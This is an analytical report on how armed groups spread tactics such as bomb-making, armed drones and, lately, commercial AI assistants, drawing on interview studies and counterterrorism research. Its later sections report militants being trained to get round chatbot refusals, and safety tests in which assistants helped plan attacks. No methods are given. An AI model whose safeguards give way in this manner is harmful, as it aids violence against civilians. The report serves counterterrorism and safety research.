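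In Mindanao, the Indonesian group Jemaah Islamiyah trained Filipino militants in several kinds of bomb-making in return for safe havens. Researchers credit the training with making the Filipino groups more effective and contributing to a rise in attacks between 2003 and 2005. In Colombia, the Provisional IRA trained FARC members in a demilitarised zone, and FARC's urban warfare improved in 2001. The IRA reportedly received cash and space to experiment with its own weapons.

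The two groups in the Colombian case had little in common ideologically. RAND concluded that groups deciding whether to take part in an exchange cared more about the capabilities they expected to gain than about shared beliefs. Jackson said that mutual benefit usually drove the relationship. This fits al Qaeda's willingness to learn from Hezbollah, and it qualifies Polo's finding that groups imitate others who share their grievances. Shared grievances may influence which groups a group imitates, but one group can train another without them if the trainer has some other reason to take part.

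Armed groups also need a safe place to exchange techniques, because teaching takes time and the people involved have to meet repeatedly without soldiers or police arriving. According to a RAND summary of the research, governments have sometimes provided such places themselves by granting havens as an incentive for peace talks. The study recommended tighter borders and measures that would make groups trust each other less, such as blocking payments between them.

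Armed groups can stop teaching each other for political reasons even when the teaching works. The Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), a separatist rebel group, had sheltered the Indonesian group Jemaah Islamiyah but began to distance itself during peace talks with the Philippine government. Crisis Group, which researches conflicts, reported that this pushed some members of Jemaah Islamiyah towards Abu Sayyaf, a more extreme group in the same region. The break reduced the MILF's access to teachers and may have improved Abu Sayyaf's.

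Such exchanges can involve very few people. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, records that the al Qaeda militant Ramzi Yousef taught both the MILF and Abu Sayyaf to use explosives in 1994. As of 2009, it put the number of Jemaah Islamiyah members working with the MILF at 30 to 40, when the MILF had 10,000 to 12,000 fighters. Even if all of them were trainers, there was only one for every 250 to 400 fighters. Experienced teachers are scarce and take risks when they travel, whereas a document can reach any number of people with no extra effort.

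Teachers also bring skills that they can use in new settings. By 2010 some experienced bomb-makers had moved from Iraq to Afghanistan, and RANE thought they had contributed to the increase in IED attacks there. The available materials were somewhat different, but RANE thought the bomb-makers' core expertise mattered most. At a workshop of the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, Jeffrey Bale said that connections to more professional groups abroad were the most important organisational factor in European jihadists' use of IEDs. He accepted that home-grown groups could carry out sophisticated attacks without such connections, but thought that outside training probably gave better results.

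These cases are good evidence that trainers can pass on complex skills, but weaker evidence that only trainers can. RAND chose groups that had exchanged technology, so a group that worked everything out alone would not appear in the study. The rise in attacks in the Philippines may also have had other causes.

### Which tactics a new information tool speeds up

The work of Knoll, Kenney and RAND suggests the hypothesis that a new information tool speeds the spread of simple tactics first, and helps complex ones spread only if it can replace a teacher.

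Suppose that learning a tactic takes r weeks of reading, meaning finding and understanding instructions, and p weeks of practice. A tool that makes the reading k times faster cuts the total from r + p to r/k + p. Here is an example with made-up numbers, where k is 3. If a simple tactic needs six weeks of reading and two of practice, the time falls from eight weeks to four. If a complex one needs six weeks of reading and 42 of practice, it falls from 48 weeks to 44. Even a tool that made the reading instantaneous would save only six of those 48 weeks. To save more, it would have to shorten the practice, for example by telling learners what they had got wrong, as trainers do. This report later considers whether an AI assistant could do that.

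The hypothesis is circular if "complex" just means "whatever turned out to need a teacher". Researchers would have to rank tactics by difficulty before tracing them, perhaps by how often groups fail when they first try them. The hypothesis would then predict that harder tactics appear later, and mostly in groups that have had contact with earlier users. If hard tactics started to appear just as quickly in groups without such contact after a new tool became available, that would suggest the tool was partly replacing teachers. Investigators would still have to rule out visits from specialists like those who worked for several groups in Iraq.

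If the internet has already removed most of the delay in finding and understanding instructions for simple tactics, an AI assistant can only remove what remains. Assistants might well help with simple tactics before complex ones without making much difference to how fast the simple ones spread.

How difficult a tactic is can also change. A complex tactic becomes simpler once a company sells a product that already does the difficult part, and a simple one becomes harder when defenders find a way to stop it.

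## Drones and the continual adjustment to countermeasures

Armed drones, meaning uncrewed aircraft that a group uses to attack, have gone through both changes. In 2005 an armed group needed a friendly government to supply one, but by 2020 it could start from a product sold to hobbyists. Armies then got better at stopping drones, so groups that already knew how to use them had to learn again. Many groups used drones only to watch and film for years before they attacked with one, and some still use them only that way.

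### How long each group took

Hezbollah had an early lead because of Iran's help. It flew a drone over northern Israel in 2004, and Iranian officials have openly acknowledged sharing the technology, according to *On the Horizon*, a 2025 article from West Point, the US military academy. *Miniature Menace*, a paper from the US Air Force's 960th Cyberspace Wing, dates the first successful drone attack by an armed group to mid-2013, when Hezbollah reportedly bombed Syrian rebels. Hamas progressed more slowly. An Israeli newspaper reported in January 2003 that Hamas members had been discussing explosive model aircraft online for months, but the drones Hamas flew into Israeli airspace in the 2014 war achieved little.

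The Islamic State, the jihadist organisation that seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014, had no such sponsor. Dass (2026), in *Understanding Terrorist Innovation*, writes that the group began buying drones that year for surveillance and propaganda films, and was using them in attacks by 2016. The Combating Terrorism Center dates the group's first killing with a drone to October 2016, when two Kurdish soldiers died. The programme peaked in spring 2017 and then shrank quickly. Hennigan (2017), in *Islamic State's Drone Operation Faltering, But U.S. Commanders See Broader Danger Ahead*, reported seven drone sightings in Iraq and Syria that September, compared with more than 60 earlier in the year.

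Other groups followed years later. The dates below for the Lake Chad basin and the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, come from *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026), which analysed 245 incidents in seven countries between September 2023 and July 2026. The date for Myanmar comes from a monograph for an Indian military think tank (Narang, 2025), and the date for Yemen comes from Dass.

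| Armed group | First armed use on record | Time since October 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance groups in Myanmar | December 2021 | 5 years 2 months |
| Al Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula (AQAP), Yemen | mid-2023 | just under 7 years |
| JNIM, al Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel | September 2023 | 6 years 11 months |
| Tuareg rebels in Mali, later the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA) | July 2024 | 7 years 9 months |
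| Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) | December 2024 | 8 years 2 months |
| Islamic State Sahel Province (ISSP) | January 2026, disputed | 9 years 3 months |

These lags are no shorter than some of those for suicide bombing. The Tamil Tigers adopted that tactic about five years after Hezbollah's first attack, and Hamas about ten. Measured from Hezbollah's drone attack in 2013, the lags in the table range from eight and a half to twelve and a half years.

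The figures need careful reading, though. Myanmar's resistance movement grew out of the military coup of February 2021, and its first drone attack came ten months after the movement began, when many of its groups were less than a year old. On the other hand, a first attack follows a long period of learning that outsiders do not see. Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that preparing a given capability takes months to years. A first attack also does not mean that a group has adopted drones.

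Lyammouri and Milnes also report that the lag between one Sahelian group and another in taking up the same capability has narrowed to as little as two months. That is the shortest gap on record, and the shortest gap tends to fall simply because there are more groups and capabilities to compare. The intervals between the first armed attacks of the four groups in the region were ten months, then five, then thirteen, so they did not shrink steadily.

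### How many groups, and who is counting

The number of groups involved clearly did change. Horowitz counted 41 groups that had used suicide attacks by mid-2006, more than twenty years after Hezbollah's first. Vision of Humanity's *How drones have shaped the nature of conflict* puts the number of non-state groups with at least one drone attack at six in 2018 and 91 in 2023, only a decade after Hezbollah's first drone attack. Over the same five years, the number of states using drones rose from 16 to 40.

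*What's driving conflict today?* (2025), by ACLED, a non-profit that records violent events worldwide, gives a far higher total of 469 non-state groups that had attacked with drones at least once in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. The figure includes gangs and cartels as well as insurgents, and a single attack is enough for a group to be counted, so it is a poor measure of adoption but a good sign of how many groups can now manage a first attempt.

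Counts of attacks disagree even more. *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (Haugstvedt, 2024) found 1,122 attacks by armed groups in open sources. According to HSToday's *Drones as a Terrorist Tool*, these took place from 2006 to 2023 and 91.3 per cent were in the Middle East and North Africa, which leaves about 98 for the rest of the world. Yet *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight* (Arnold, 2026) cites an ACLED count of over 2,100 strikes by Myanmar's resistance groups alone since 2021. Some of those came after Haugstvedt's data end, but probably not enough to explain the difference. Drone use in wars that get little coverage may seem to have started later and been less frequent than it was.

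In Colombia, ACLED recorded one drone attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the defence ministry recorded none, 61 and 333, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). The two counts differ by about a factor of two in 2025, but both rise steeply, starting about seven years after the Islamic State's first killing by drone. By 2025 almost all of Colombia's major armed groups were thought to have armed drones. A tactic can evidently take years to reach a country and then spread quickly within it.

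### Shops, films and trainers

The most obvious cause is that companies started selling capable drones to anybody. Chávez and Swed, in *Violent Nonstate Exploitation of Commercial Drones*, place the turning point at around 2013, when drones, previously limited to groups with unusual capacity, became available to a broad and growing range of them. The Islamic State bought its equipment through front companies and ordinary suppliers across Europe, the Middle East and Asia. NDTV's *In Myanmar's Civil Strife, The Drone War Has Started Fighting Itself* lists consumer and agricultural drones, online tutorials and smuggling networks among the Myanmar resistance's resources.

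Commercial availability alone would not explain the timing, because the same products could be bought in Mali, or at least smuggled there, in 2017 as in 2023. Groups also had to believe that the tactic worked. In January 2017 the Islamic State released a video of nearly a dozen attacks from the air, and *On the Horizon* describes how such propaganda spread the tactic worldwide while exaggerating its effect. Armed drones, unusually, film their own results. A video like this helps a leader decide to try the tactic, but it is much less useful to the person who has to learn it, because nobody publishes the failures.

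Some groups learned from their enemies, a route that research on suicide bombing hardly considers. Dass credits the Islamic State with a large influence on the PKK, a Kurdish armed group that fought against it. Hezbollah had been a target of drones, since Israel used one to guide the airstrike that killed Hezbollah's leader in 1992. Polo's finding that groups imitate others who share their grievances may hold for terrorism in general but be a weak guide to the spread of drones, because a group under attack from the air doesn't need to identify with the attacker to see that drones are useful.

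The spread of drone tactics is easiest to trace through trainers. In late 2024 the Islamic State sent 13 of them from the Middle East to the Lake Chad basin to teach ISWAP's fighters to operate drones. ISWAP was already among the early African users of drones, which it used for surveillance during attacks, according to an article in Lawfare, a US national-security publication. Its first documented armed drone attack came on 24 December 2024, at about the time the trainers arrived, although their exact arrival date would be needed to show that they caused the shift to armed attacks.

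ISWAP may then have passed on what it had learned to ISSP, which attacked the airport and air base in Niger's capital, Niamey, in late January 2026, reportedly with drones. Serwat (2026) points out in *Reported drone use in the Niamey airport attack is the first-ever* that militants in an Islamic State video of the attack speak Kanuri, a language more common around Lake Chad, which may mean that experienced ISWAP operators took part. Dass also thinks ISWAP probably supported the attack. Accounts differ on whether the drones attacked anything or only observed. If they did attack, ISSP may have relied on ISWAP's operators as much as on its tactics.

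The first armed group in a region to use drones may later learn from one that started after it. JNIM began using drones ten months before the Tuareg rebels in Mali, but the rebels then moved through more advanced kinds of drone faster than JNIM had. The Policy Center for the New South suggests that skills may have passed to JNIM from the Tuareg-led Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), through joint operations and former FLA members who had joined JNIM.

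Chávez and Swed, in *The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption*, tested the importance of such ties on 998 armed groups between 1995 and 2019. A group's affiliations with other groups were the strongest predictor of whether it had a drone programme, ahead of Iranian sponsorship, which also mattered. Horowitz got the same result for suicide bombing, but this study covered four times as many groups and a technology that anyone could buy. It has the same weakness, since groups that want drones may seek out allies that have them. The data also end in 2019, before drone use rose in Myanmar, Colombia and the Sahel, so they can't show whether ties still matter as much.

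### Wars as schools

Several of these trainers learned their skills in other people's wars. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that wars act as hubs where fighters develop skills under pressure and then pass them on, either because people travel there to train or because governments equip their allies. Groups can download or buy the technology, but fighting in a war also gives them the tacit knowledge of how to use it when an enemy is trying to stop them.

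The best-publicised examples of armed groups learning drone warfare from others are weaker than they first appear, because the groups already had their own drone programmes. Members of Mexican cartels have reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn drone warfare, but Kempkey and colleagues note that the rise in cartel drone attacks came before those reports. Attacks rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, and there were 260 in the first half of 2023 alone. Ukraine also reportedly sent about 150 drones and 20 experienced operators to Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the Syrian group that took Damascus in December 2024. According to the same reporting, the help was modest, and HTS had been producing drones since 2019.

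That fits Kempkey and colleagues' conclusion that training in a war makes attacks more likely to succeed without making many more people want to attempt them. They cite Thomas Hegghammer's research on Western jihadists who fought abroad, which found that at most one in nine came back to join a plot at home, but that plots with a returned fighter were more likely to kill.

Armed groups can also learn from distant wars. Narang argues that the intense use of drones in Ukraine from October 2022 prompted Myanmar's resistance groups to step up their own strikes in 2023 and to copy Ukrainian innovations. If so, fairly demanding techniques spread through indirect diffusion, which Knoll found only for simpler bombs in Iraq. But the resistance had been attacking with drones since 2021, and a large offensive against the army in late 2023 would have increased the number of strikes even without Ukraine's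 example. Narang's claim that the groups copied particular innovations is more convincing than the claim that Ukraine prompted them to carry out more strikes.

*On the Horizon* describes the history of armed groups' drone use as long plateaus separated by short bursts of innovation. The Islamic State's programme was one burst, and from about 2018 to 2024 most groups did roughly what it had done. It predicted that the war in Ukraine would set off the next burst. There is some sign of that in the Sahel, where by July 2025 the FLA reportedly had a type of drone that first appeared in the Ukraine war.

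### The case that drone warfare spreads slowly

Gilli and Gilli, who disputed Horowitz's account of suicide bombing, had expected much less of this. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016) they question the common assumption that military hardware spreads easily in a globalised world. They argue that designing and building advanced weapons takes laboratories, test sites, factories and experience that a country cannot easily borrow from other fields, and that using them well takes trained people, support units and infrastructure. They tested this on three types of military drone and found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt them. They concluded that fears about the spread of drone warfare were significantly exaggerated.

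For advanced systems, the argument has held up among armed groups too. When a drone requires a laboratory and a factory, they have mostly had to rely on a state that has both. Dass attributes the drone capabilities of the Houthis, the movement that controls much of Yemen, to their ties with Iran, and *On the Horizon* treats the Houthis' long-range drones as the notable exception to the plateau after 2018. Iran also backed Hezbollah and Hamas.

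The industrial part of the argument fails for cheap drones because it assumes that whoever wants the weapon must also develop it. Consumer electronics companies had already developed these drones for other reasons and recovered the cost from photographers and farmers. The article came out in the year the Islamic State first killed with a drone. It was about military systems, so the hundreds of armed groups that have used drones since then don't refute its claims about those systems, but they do count against its broader reassurance about drone warfare.

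The organisational part has held up better. The Islamic State put its drones under a committee for military manufacturing, with a specialised unit and recruits who had science and engineering backgrounds. HTS and the FLA also created dedicated drone units. In Myanmar, *Drone warfare and technological change in Myanmar*, from the Centre on Armed Groups, finds that decentralisation encouraged the resistance to innovate but fragmented its command, which made larger coordinated operations harder. But drones seem to require less of an organisation than suicide bombing did, because nobody has to volunteer to die, and that may be why so many more groups have at least tried them.

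Supply still limits armed groups that rely on drones made by others. Lyammouri and Milnes think a limited stock of drones, rather than a lack of skill, probably keeps the Sahelian groups from carrying out more damaging attacks. They base this on modelling, not on direct observation of the groups' stocks, but it agrees with what happened in Myanmar.

### Losing a lead

Myanmar's resistance groups had a long head start in drone warfare, attacking with commercial drones from December 2021. Richard Horsey of Crisis Group wrote in War on the Rocks that this was a key element in their unprecedented battlefield successes. By July 2025 they were losing the advantage. Deutsche Welle's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* (2025) reported that jamming and supply problems were crippling their fleets while the army used more and more drones of its own, drawing on Russian and Chinese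 technology. *Drone arms race intensifies in Asia Pacific* (Su Mon Thant, 2026) puts the total since 2021 at more than 4,700 strikes. Compared with the earlier figure of 2,100 for the resistance, this suggests that the army had carried out about as many strikes or more, although the two counts may not cover exactly the same period.

Rossiter (2018), in *Drone usage by militant groups*, predicted a back-and-forth between drones and countermeasures, as with earlier military innovations. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022), in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, describe air warfare as an enduring competition between hiders and finders. One side finds a tactic that works, the other counters it, and the first has to adapt. The Islamic State's collapse in 2017 is a less clear example, because US airstrikes and the loss of territory contributed as much as any defence against drones.

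Suicide bombing also met countermeasures, such as checkpoints, barriers and armed guards, and groups responded by choosing different targets. But the difficult part of that tactic was organisational, and the countermeasures did not make that knowledge obsolete. For example, al Qaeda's delegation trained with Hezbollah in 1993, ten years after the barracks bombing. What a drone operator needs to know depends much more on the countermeasures the other side is using at the time. A trainer who left Mosul in 2017 and had not worked with drones since would have a lot to catch up on in Myanmar in 2025.

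The speed of learning matters more when defenders counter each version of a tactic quickly. Suppose a version works for T months before defenders can stop it, and the group then needs L months to learn the next one. The group has a working tactic for a share T/(T + L) of the time. With made-up numbers, if T is 12 and L is 6, that share is two-thirds, and halving the learning time raises it to 80 per cent. If a version lasts ten years (the core of suicide bombing lasted longer), the same halving raises the share only from about 95 per cent to 98. The formula assumes that a group starts on the next version only after the old one fails. Lyammouri and Milnes find that the next capability is usually already in development, so capable groups can do better than this.

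Drone users and defenders adapt to each other faster in some places than in others. In the Sahel this cycle had barely started by mid-2026, since defenders used a counter-drone system in only ten of the 245 incidents. In Lyammouri and Milnes's simulation, integrated defences cut expected losses at fixed sites by 48 to 89 per cent, but the defenders' performance declined over time unless they kept upgrading.

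JNIM, meanwhile, carried out more drone attacks than any other group in the region but had shown no new capability for over a year, perhaps because nothing was forcing it to adapt. The FLA faced the same poorly equipped defenders but kept adapting. By July 2025 it reportedly had a type of drone that the armies in Ukraine had introduced to get around countermeasures, few of which existed in Mali. A group can therefore adopt an adjustment from another war before it faces the same problem at home, and defenders who buy countermeasures that worked elsewhere last year may find that local groups can already get around them.

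### Access without adoption

Some groups have had drones and people willing to teach them, yet have rarely used the drones as weapons. Al-Shabaab in Somalia is the main example. ADF Magazine, a US military publication on African security, reports that the group works with the Houthis to develop its drones, and according to Dass, a 2024 UN report suggested that it was recruiting engineers. Yet it has mostly used drones to watch security forces and identify targets. ISWAP now attacks with drones, but rarely. Serwat counts 10 attacks and 6 surveillance missions by ISWAP from 2024 to early February 2026, compared with more than 100 cases of drone violence by JNIM since 2023.

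One reason is that the old methods still work. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that armed groups are mostly conservative, because a failed experiment wastes scarce resources and may expose them to the police. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the past decade. A group that can already ambush convoys and raid bases may gain more from a drone that locates soldiers than from one that attacks them. Rossiter likewise found that whether a group used drones depended heavily on the conflict's setting and the group's aims, as well as on its capacity.

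Leaders can also change their minds about using drones. AQAP had watched the Islamic State's drone programme rise and fall without starting an armed one of its own. Dass traces AQAP's first drone attacks, in mid-2023, to its leader at the time, Khaled Batarfi, who wanted to improve the declining group's image. The Houthis helped AQAP get the drones, despite their religious differences. Drones had been available for years, and Houthi help probably had been too.

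## What armed groups are known to do with AI assistants

At least one armed group began using an AI assistant within about two years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but outsiders knew little about such use until July 2026. Before then, according to France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), researchers mostly relied on traces that militants left in internet forums and Telegram groups, and they thought the groups largely used AI for propaganda, disinformation and recruitment. Groups publish propaganda on purpose but have reason to hide how they plan attacks, so these traces would have looked much the same whether or not the planners were also using AI.

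### Interviews with former members of Boko Haram

Antonia Juelich, who studies technology and terrorism at the University of Cambridge, published *God has helped us, and so will AI* on 10 July 2026. The title comes from a remark by a former commander. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in north-east Nigeria. She told France 24 that she had worked on the case for almost a decade and still had to build a lot of trust before people would talk.

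Boko Haram is a jihadist movement whose insurgency in Nigeria began in 2009. Its two rival factions are ISWAP, the Islamic State affiliate that received 13 drone trainers in late 2024, and JAS, known by the initials of its Arabic name. Juelich interviewed former members of both, so she could compare accounts from opposite sides of the feud.

According to ADF Magazine, her interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists. Both factions kept ordinary fighters away from the AI tools, so interviews with only rank-and-file defectors would have produced mostly hearsay. Some of the 27 interviewees may still have been describing what others did.

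Reports differ on when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) gives 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, while France 24 puts the most recent in mid-2025. Juelich, who conducted them, writes in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) that she did so in summer 2025 and early 2026. The earlier dates are probably those of the events the interviewees described. According to *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, an AFP report published by eNCA, the study covers the use of AI in 2023 and 2024, and only one former member could speak about 2025. The assistants the study describes are therefore two or three years old, and any findings about 2025 probably come from very few witnesses.

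The former members said they had used ChatGPT and five other commercial assistants for help with planning, logistics, weapons and security, and to work out afterwards what had gone wrong in an attack. Juelich told the Washington Examiner (*How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, 2026) that they treated AI as a general-purpose technology for any question that came up. She told AFP that the step-by-step instructions and the chance to ask specific questions were new compared with the internet. Being able to ask questions, which a written recipe doesn't allow, might let an assistant do part of a teacher's job.

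### Teachers for a tool that might replace teachers

Both factions nevertheless learned to use AI assistants from people. Former ISWAP members described repeated training sessions that foreign operatives held in the group's camps between 2023 and 2025. HSToday reports that 30 to 50 people attended one session, a mix of leaders and chosen fighters from across the area where ISWAP operates. A former member told Juelich that the trainers gathered "the top people in a room" and used a projector to show them how the technology worked.

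The trainers, whom the interviewees linked to the Islamic State, also brought laptops, encrypted internet connections and online accounts, according to ADF Magazine. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* adds that they gave some of the training online, supplied paid subscriptions and provided support for several years. Some of the training covered how to deal with an assistant's refusals. JAS also received training, through different jihadist contacts.

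Juelich concludes, according to HSToday, that know-how about AI is spreading through the channels armed groups already used to teach each other about weapons, drones and fighting methods. Two armed groups learned about AI assistants by direct diffusion, much as al Qaeda's delegation learned from Hezbollah in 1993. This happened even though AI assistants should be more likely than other innovations to spread by imitation alone, since anyone with a phone can use one and a beginner can ask it how to begin.

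There are at least three explanations for why the trainers mattered, and they have different implications for groups without contacts abroad. The trainers may have mattered mainly as suppliers, because it is hard to buy an encrypted laptop or pay for a subscription from a camp near Lake Chad. In that case, a group in a city with good internet access could do without them. They may have mattered because using an assistant well for purposes it is meant to refuse takes skill, which would leave isolated groups at a disadvantage. Or their visits may have served mostly to persuade leaders, since commanders may take a demonstration by respected allies more seriously than a younger fighter's enthusiasm for an app. The interviews give some support to each explanation, but they aren't enough to tell which mattered most. Both factions interviewed had contacts abroad, so the interviews also can't show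 how a group without any would have fared.

AI assistants reached ISWAP by a familiar route, but unusually fast. Consumer drones became widely available around 2013, and ISWAP's first documented armed drone attack came about eleven years later, in December 2024. The Islamic State began training ISWAP to use AI in around 2023, within about a year of ChatGPT's release, and ASIS International dates most of the use in the study to 2024. The comparison is rough, because the AI dates come from memory and ISWAP used drones for surveillance before it attacked with them, but the difference is still large. A drone has to be smuggled in and flown under fire, whereas an assistant needs a computer and an internet connection. Diffusion that depends on trainers evidently isn't slow when the trainers already have a group to go to and little equipment to carry.

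### The AI units

Former members said that both factions had set up specialist AI units. ASIS International estimates that each unit had five to 20 people. The units put questions to the assistants, turned the answers into advice for the chain of command, and trained commanders. They also managed accounts on several platforms, with help from Islamic State contacts outside Nigeria. If adoption means repeated use, both factions had adopted AI assistants.

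The units also help armed groups keep knowledge after losing the people who have it, which RAND identified as a problem in its research on how such groups learn. HSToday argues that once a Boko Haram faction has staff, devices, payments and rules for access, it can carry on after losing its best operator.

Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools. They passed questions up to a commander or a member of the unit, who consulted an assistant and sent the answer back. According to Small Wars Journal, leaders restricted access to trusted, trained operators to keep oversight. As a result, the person describing a problem to the assistant often had not seen it happen. A fighter in the field might leave out an important detail, and the operator might not know to ask about it. On the other hand, a specialist who asks such questions every day probably asks them better than a beginner would.

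Horowitz's work on suicide bombing may help explain why the factions managed this so easily. A large insurgency needs few resources to set up a unit of five to 20 people, and the unit gives bomb-makers and field commanders an extra source of advice without requiring them to give up their standing. Suicide bombing required much more change from the groups that adopted it.

According to the study, similar training has probably reached other Islamic State affiliates, because the organisation runs its provinces as one network and passes technical skills between them. This inference is reasonable, and the Islamic State has already sent drone trainers to ISWAP. But ISWAP is a favourable case for such training, since it split from Boko Haram, which ASIS International reports is known as one of the most adaptable armed groups. Al-Shabaab, by contrast, has made limited use of drones despite having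 both the technology and willing teachers.

### What the interviews leave open

The study relies on what former members told Juelich from memory. They may have played down their own part, made their group sound more formidable than it was, or exaggerated the role of a new technology because it makes a good story. But members of two hostile factions with separate trainers gave similar accounts. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to uncover.

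Juelich did not measure how much AI improved either faction's capabilities. Her interviewees described better explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units, but these improvements could have many sources. The Islamic State was sending ISWAP experienced people throughout these years, and they presumably also taught skills unrelated to chatbots. Fighters who had been at war for over a decade were also learning from their own mistakes. A former member who credits an AI assistant with an improvement may be right, but the interviews have no comparison group, such as units of the same faction without access to AI.

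According to HSToday, the study does not claim that AI made possible any attack that would otherwise have been impossible. In a passage quoted by ASIS International, the study seems to go further, stating that improvements in several areas together enabled complex operations, such as coordinated drone attacks on several sites, that no single improvement could have made possible. The example leading up to that claim, in which AI helps with recruiting people who know about aviation and then with studying airport security, reads more like an illustration than something the interviewees had done. The cautious reading also fits better with what is known about ISWAP, which has rarely used its drones to attack.

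Others hold evidence that could fill some of these gaps. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that AI companies may notice suspicious user behaviour, intelligence agencies may have classified reports, and researchers may learn things from interviews, but nobody combines this information. Public knowledge of how insurgents use AI assistants in the field therefore depends heavily on 27 people from one war. This evidence may understate use elsewhere or make one unusually keen movement look typical.

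### Plots by individuals and small cells

The evidence from Europe and North America concerns a different kind of attacker. In October 2026 the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague published *“Tell me how to make a bomb”*, by Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova. The article counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in the two regions since the beginning of 2025 in which people used generative AI, and analyses twelve violent plots that had support from chatbots. It covers the use of AI in operations, not propaganda.

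These plots involved individuals and small cells, so they provide little evidence about exchange between armed groups. A lone attacker has no affiliate to train and no hierarchy through which a method could become routine. The plots do show that people use AI assistants for violent purposes without an Islamic State instructor introducing them to the tools, so trainers are evidently not necessary for basic use. Trainers may be necessary for the organised, sustained use that Juelich's interviewees described, or they may just have been how that use happened to reach Boko Haram.

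It is hard to know how much the assistants contributed. The article opens with a teenager whom Montreal police arrested in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. The teenager "is alleged to have used artificial intelligence in the potential planning" of it. The police have not released the details, so the allegation could cover anything from one idle question to weeks of consultation.

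As more people use AI assistants for everyday tasks, more attackers will turn out to have used one, even if it didn't help them. Most plotters have presumably used a search engine too, but that doesn't show how many plots search engines made possible. Small Wars Journal cites work by Broekaert and Webber that found a significant increase in documented plots involving commercial AI tools during 2025. Some of that increase must reflect the tools' growing popularity, and some may reflect police and journalists starting to look for AI use. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would need to compare plots with and without it, for example by how long the planning took or how often the attack failed. That would be difficult with a dozen cases, because plots differ in many other ways.

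A case in India falls between the lone attacker and the insurgency. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports findings by the monitoring organisation Tech Against Terrorism that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell used ChatGPT in its research before the deadly explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. The cell had at least an ideological connection to a large network. But its use of ChatGPT does not show whether it also had human teachers, or how much it learned from each source.

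### Safeguards after 2024

AI companies train their assistants to refuse requests for help with violence. Boko Haram's trained users found the refusals "manageable rather than prohibitive", as quoted in ADF Magazine, but they were mostly using the assistants in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that their systems are built to refuse such requests, and OpenAI said it can disable accounts and block related ones. ASIS International reports that AI companies say their safety measures have improved significantly since the period of the study. If so, the experience of Juelich's interviewees may be out of date.

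Two sets of tests from 2026 suggest that the problem remains. In November, the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported on its tests of four popular assistants. The assistants refused at first, but their safeguards did not hold consistently, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 AI models with more than 2,300 requests drawn from real cases. Deutsche Welle reports that 32 per cent of the requests, roughly 740, produced usable information. ICCT's article misapplies this figure to models, saying that a third of them gave responses helpful to terrorists. In October, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that three in five models had failed Tech Against Terrorism's safety test. The two figures are compatible because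 a model can fail the test overall while refusing most requests.

ASIS International also gives a refusal rate of 57 per cent for the organisation's tests. If that comes from the same round as the 32 per cent, about one request in nine got an answer of no real use, so counting every non-refusal as help would overstate how often models gave real help. All these figures describe only what a model will write, as judged by testers at a desk. They leave out everything a group would still have to do with the answer, which is most of the work for complex tactics.

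### The sceptics' case

Many specialists think, with good reason, that the threat from AI-assisted terrorism is overstated. Much of their argument predates the Cambridge study, so parts of it may no longer hold.

The argument is that armed groups need tools that are cheap, easy to get and reliable. On this view, a chatbot adds little to a method that already works, and its mistakes could kill the person who trusts it. It mostly makes a group more efficient, by finding information faster, summarising it better and answering at any hour. But an experienced bomb-maker is already a better adviser, and a chatbot cannot supply recruits or explosives.

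Exaggerating the threat also does harm, and this is the sceptical argument that people concerned about AI most often ignore. Money and attention spent on exotic scenarios are not available for countering the ordinary methods that kill most victims. Governments can use fear of a new technology to justify surveillance that they would otherwise struggle to defend, and CSIS lists surveillance risks among the likely effects of AI in this field, alongside better tools for counterterrorism. Alarm can also make a technology more attractive to armed groups. Film of the Islamic State's drones exaggerated what they had achieved and helped persuade other groups to get them, and headlines about terrorists who praise chatbots might likewise encourage other groups to use them.

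Clara Broekaert and Colin Clarke made a related criticism in an article on the Islamic State and AI for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. They accept that new technologies have often helped extremists, such as when extremists built recruitment pipelines on social media before the platforms had moderators. But they object to the technologically deterministic assumption that any new destructive tactic a technology makes possible must transform terrorism or lead to mass violence.

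The Cambridge study found that both factions of Boko Haram adopted AI within about two years and used it throughout their operations. This counts against the common sceptical belief that jihadist groups would take up AI slowly and use it mostly for propaganda. The study covers only one movement, but one clear case is enough to show that slow adoption is not a general rule.

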